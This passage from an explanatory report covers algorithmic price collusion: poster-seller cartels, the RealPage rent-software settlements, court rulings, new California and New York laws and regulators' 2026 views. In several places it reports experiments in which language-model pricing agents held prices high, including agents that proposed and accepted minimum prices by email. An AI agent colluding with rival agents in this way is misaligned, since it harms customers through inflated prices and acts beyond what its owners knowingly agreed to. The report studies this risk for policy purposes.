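Competition authorities can demand a firm's contracts, messages and code, while researchers who study prices usually have to guess what software the firm uses. Enforcement cases therefore show more directly how software has helped rivals raise prices. In the cases authorities have established so far, either people agreed on prices and used software to carry out the agreement, or a shared platform linked the firms. No authority or court appears to have established that separately developed agents learned to collude on their own.

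### Software that carries out an agreement

Trod and GB eye, two companies that sold posters and frames on Amazon's British site, agreed not to undercut each other there, and they set their repricing software accordingly. In August 2016 the CMA found that they had broken competition law. According to a briefing on the legal website Mondaq, the CMA fined Trod £163,371 and gave GB eye immunity for reporting the cartel. *United States v. Topkins* (2015) also concerned posters sold on Amazon. David Topkins had written code that set prices as he and other sellers had agreed. He pleaded guilty to price fixing and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

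These agreements would have been illegal without any software. The software saved the sellers from adjusting their prices by hand, but it learned nothing.

Software can spread a high price to firms that never agreed to it, as a European case shows. In 2018 the European Commission fined Asus, Denon & Marantz, Philips and Pioneer a total of €111 million for restricting the prices that online retailers could charge. Many large retailers used software that automatically matched competitors' prices, so if a manufacturer stopped one retailer from discounting, the others' software had no discount to match.

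### Rivals on one platform

Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a shared booking system called Eturas. Its administrator sent them a message about capping online discounts, and the system then limited discounts to 3%. The agencies did not have to discuss the cap with each other. In January 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in price fixing, unless they publicly distanced themselves from the cap or reported it to the authorities.

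The ruling lets a court infer cooperation from what a firm knew and did not object to. A court would find it harder to infer cooperation between two hardware stores whose separate agents had learned to keep prices high, because neither store would have received a message about a common plan. The case would be less clear if a store noticed what its agent was doing and let it continue.

The largest dispute over a shared pricing tool concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used nonpublic, competitively sensitive information from competing landlords to set rents. It also alleged that some features limited rent decreases or aligned prices between landlords, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing property managers shared such information.

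Private data from signed leases shows a landlord what rivals' tenants will actually pay, including any discounts, while advertisements show only the asking rent. Landlords have more reason to offer discounts when they can hide them from each other, so sharing lease data could help them keep rents high even without a feature that discourages rent cuts.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated how pricing software affected American rents. They combined records of which property managers had adopted the software with rent data from 2005 to 2019. Buildings that used it raised rents more when demand was strong and lowered them more when demand was weak, so the software was partly responding to the market. Calder-Wang and Kim then tested whether the remaining pattern was better explained by each landlord maximising its own profit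 or by landlords using the same software maximising their joint profit. The second explanation fitted the data better. They estimated that this coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an apartment.

In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers built on their approach and arrived at about $70 a month. The gap between the two figures shows how much such estimates depend on the period, the markets covered and the assumed demand. Neither figure directly measures what rents would have been without the software.

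### How the RealPage cases ended

The Justice Department and RealPage announced a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025, which needed a court's approval. The table shows its main terms.

| Subject | What RealPage must do |
|---|---|
| Recommending rents | Stop using competitors' nonpublic, competitively sensitive information |
| Training its models | Use nonpublic data only if it is at least 12 months old, and no data on active leases |
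| Geography | Use no models that determine effects for areas smaller than a state |
| Features | Remove or redesign those that limit rent decreases or align competitors' prices |
| Surveys and meetings | Stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, and stop discussing pricing strategies or trends drawn from nonpublic data |
| Enforcement | Accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government sue landlords that used the software |

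According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), the settlement includes no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing. One critic, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'*, said it gives "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". That seems too strong, since the terms remove the private data that much of the government's case relied on. But landlords can still use the same software with public data. Restrictions on private data would not have stopped the sellers in the pricing experiments, many of which reached high prices while seeing only their own results and, at most, their rivals' posted prices.

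Renters also sued dozens of corporate landlords that were RealPage customers, accusing them of fixing rents. In October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements with the renters worth about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The settlements also limit what some states can recover. In July the judge ruled that five attorneys general could seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not damages for their residents (Koenig, 2026, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

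Other state claims continued. The landlord LivCor, a Blackstone subsidiary, agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. RealPage argued that its federal settlement left the states with nothing to pursue. In September, a group of states asked a North Carolina court to reject that argument, according to Monterose (2026) in *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. These settlements spare renters the risk of losing at trial, but they also mean no trial has tested how much of the rent increase the software caused.

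### A common vendor and separate agents

A vendor that serves two competing landlords can combine their private data and recommend rents that suit both, so neither landlord's software has to learn how the other will respond. Two separately trained agents can use only what they observe, such as the rival's advertised price, and each has to learn on its own that a price cut would trigger another. The RealPage case is therefore evidence that shared software can raise prices, but it provides little evidence about whether independent agents can learn to do so.

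The legal difference is just as large. Each landlord has a contract with the vendor, and if the landlords know that their competitors supply data on the same terms, a court may be able to infer an agreement among them. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub, which two stores with separate agents don't have.

Competitors don't break American antitrust law just by using the same vendor. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled against hotel guests who had sued Las Vegas hotels for using the same pricing software. The court found that the hotels' separate decisions to license the software did not restrain competition between them. Two hardware stores that both use Gemini would probably resemble these hotels more than RealPage's customers, provided Google doesn't use one store's private data to advise the other.

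### Why the law usually allows tacit collusion

American law prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. European and British law also cover "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, without a formal agreement. These laws usually don't apply when two stores watch each other's prices and independently decide that a price cut isn't worthwhile. According to the Belgian legal site Lexgo, parallel conduct is generally not unlawful in itself, though it can be hard to distinguish from illegal price signalling.

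The rule has a practical basis. A store has to consider how its rival will react, and a court could hardly order it to ignore what it knows. If the court ordered a lower price instead, it would have to decide what that price should be. That requires the same information about costs and demand that is needed to measure collusion, and this information is hard to get outside the laboratory. The regret audit proposed by Hartline and colleagues would not require proof of an agreement, but it also needs good information about costs.

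Agents that write to each other raise a different problem. In the vending-machine simulations, agents proposed and accepted minimum prices by email. If two stores' agents did this without the owners' knowledge, a court would have to decide whether the written agreement was one the stores had made. Another Mondaq briefing describes the British requirement as "a meeting of (human) minds", which suggests it was not. But firms can already be liable for cartels that their employees form without management's knowledge, and courts could extend that reasoning to agents without changing the law on tacit collusion.

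In a market investigation, Britain's CMA can order changes to a market where firms coordinate tacitly, without showing that they had an agreement or that anyone broke the law. It can even make a company sell part of its business. These remedies make more sense than a fine if customers are overpaying because of how several agents interact and no single firm intended it.

In its lawsuit against Amazon, the US Federal Trade Commission alleges that a program called Project Nessie looked for products on which other online stores would follow a price increase, raised those prices, and kept them high once the others had followed. The claim relies on a ban on unfair methods of competition, which does not require an agreement. Amazon says the program was meant to stop price matching from producing unsustainably low prices, and that it has abandoned the program. Even if the Commission wins, the case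 would concern a strategy that people designed for one firm to use on its rivals' software, though it would still be closer to tacit collusion than the RealPage case is.

### New laws in California and New York

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", which it defines as a method, used by two or more persons, that uses competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. Because the definition is not limited to private data, it could include a language model that two stores both use to react to each other's advertised prices, but not two agents that the stores developed separately.

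AB 325 prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and separately prohibits coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. Two stores that adopt the same model's recommended prices without any agreement or coercion would therefore not violate the law.

California's antitrust law may still make such cases easier to bring. A complaint now has to make an agreement plausible, but it doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Customers who suspect a cartel may therefore get far enough into a lawsuit to request the agents' prompts and logs. If the logs show that the agents never communicated and only reacted to each other's prices, the customers would probably lose.

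New York's law, in force since 15 December 2025, applies only to residential rents but goes further there. It targets software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting information such as rents or lease dates from two or more landlords, processing it with an algorithm, and recommending rents or other lease terms. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents based on such recommendations can be treated as having agreed not to compete, so the state does not have to prove a separate agreement. RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the law violates free speech because it also covers advice based on public information.

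Neither law appears to cover rival agents that were developed separately and learned to keep prices high using only public prices. Legislators have mainly made it easier to act against shared software, the problem already seen in the cases.

### What authorities reported in 2026

Several authorities have warned that AI agents could collude on their own. Almost all of their evidence comes from research, much of it from the experiments and field studies described earlier.

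The CMA's March 2026 blog post *AI and collusion* lists simulations by Calvano and colleagues and Fish and colleagues, along with "a few real-world, empirical studies", including the one on German petrol stations. It says there is "no overall consensus". It cites the poster cartel as an example of software carrying out an agreement, but gives no case of autonomous collusion. It advises firms that use language models for pricing to test how different prompts affect prices and to consider explicit instructions against collusion, but not to rely on those instructions alone, since they had mixed results in the experiments.

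A CMA paper published the same month, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), has a short passage on "agentic collusion". It warns that interaction between firms' agents could weaken competition, but reports no new test or investigation of this. A law firm's summary on Mondaq makes the passage sound more like a research result by saying the CMA's "research and analysis identifies a distinct competition risk".

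The Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, examined the market for AI agents in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). Its experiment with two agents looked at how they recommend products and refer to sources, not at prices. The risk of collusion came up in its consultation. According to its press release, *AI agents*, collusion could arise if agents took part in price negotiations. Shopping agents that complete purchases were not yet available in France.

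OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. If two stores each chose a developer at random, in proportion to market share, they would pick the same one at least 23% of the time. Stores may well choose pricing software differently from how ordinary users choose agents, but many competitors could still end up with agents built on the same model.

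In May 2026 Alvin Koh, chief executive of Singapore's competition authority, said that preliminary findings from its study of the local economy did not show algorithmic collusion to be a significant risk there (Galvez, 2026, *Singapore regulator says companies liable for AI antitrust harms*). Firms did not yet rely heavily on outside AI pricing tools, and the authority had not identified pricing strategies that suggested collusion. When it published the study in November, it warned that AI systems could learn to coordinate prices with competitors (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore watchdog flags AI risks to competition, consumers*). The two statements are compatible, since collusion through AI may be rare today because few firms use AI to set prices.

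| Authority | What it found | What it warned could happen |
|---|---|---|
| CMA, Britain | A cartel that people formed and software carried out | Agents weaken competition without anyone telling them to |
| Autorité de la concurrence, France | Three developers dominate the market for agents | Agents collude once they can negotiate prices |
| CCS, Singapore | Little use of outside AI pricing tools and no pricing that suggests collusion | AI systems learn to coordinate prices |

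Three current investigations concern shared information. The CMA opened one in February 2026 into hotel chains suspected of sharing sensitive information through a data company. Poland is investigating banks that may have coordinated loan prices with algorithms fed by a shared credit database, and drug wholesalers that may have exchanged data through their IT systems. The European Commission also has several cartel investigations involving algorithmic pricing and is reviewing pricing algorithms on a large scale for signs of unusual conduct.

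The lack of established cases is only weak evidence that agents do not collude unaided. Unaided collusion leaves no meeting or message to find, and Koh expects no "smoking gun between human actors". Authorities might also be unable to prosecute it if they found it, which gives them less reason to look. But they can study markets without alleging an offence, and their published inquiries have not found a case either.

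### Who should be liable

Authorities broadly agree that a firm can't escape responsibility by blaming its software. In Koh's own view, firms should answer for foreseeable harm from algorithms they supply or use. The CMA says businesses remain responsible for prices shaped by AI, and that pricing consultants can also be liable if they pass sensitive information between rivals.

This determines who is responsible for an agent's conduct, but not whether the conduct is illegal. Harrington, who thinks American law doesn't cover autonomous collusion, proposed banning certain kinds of pricing algorithms. Such a ban would remove the need to prove an agreement, but someone would have to define the banned algorithms without also banning ordinary reactions to a competitor's price. The difficulty with a standard based on foreseeable harm is that a store that gives its agent a common instruction to protect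 profits may not expect collusion, although anyone who had read Fish and colleagues' experiment could foresee it.

Lee's experiment makes it harder to decide whom to punish, because the firm whose agent holds prices up may gain the least. In the market that paired Gemini with DeepSeek, each Gemini seller gained about 0.085 per period compared with competition, and each DeepSeek seller gained about 0.116.

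If a regulator fined only the Gemini sellers, prices might well fall, because the others depended on Gemini's high price. But the DeepSeek sellers would keep their gain, which was larger. If every seller instead had to repay its customers the difference between its price and the competitive price of 1.33, a DeepSeek seller would repay almost exactly what it had gained. A Gemini seller would repay about 0.102, or 19% more than it had gained, because it lost sales by charging more. Repayment would remove the gain from both strategies without anyone having to decide which agent led, though the regulator would still have to know the competitive price.
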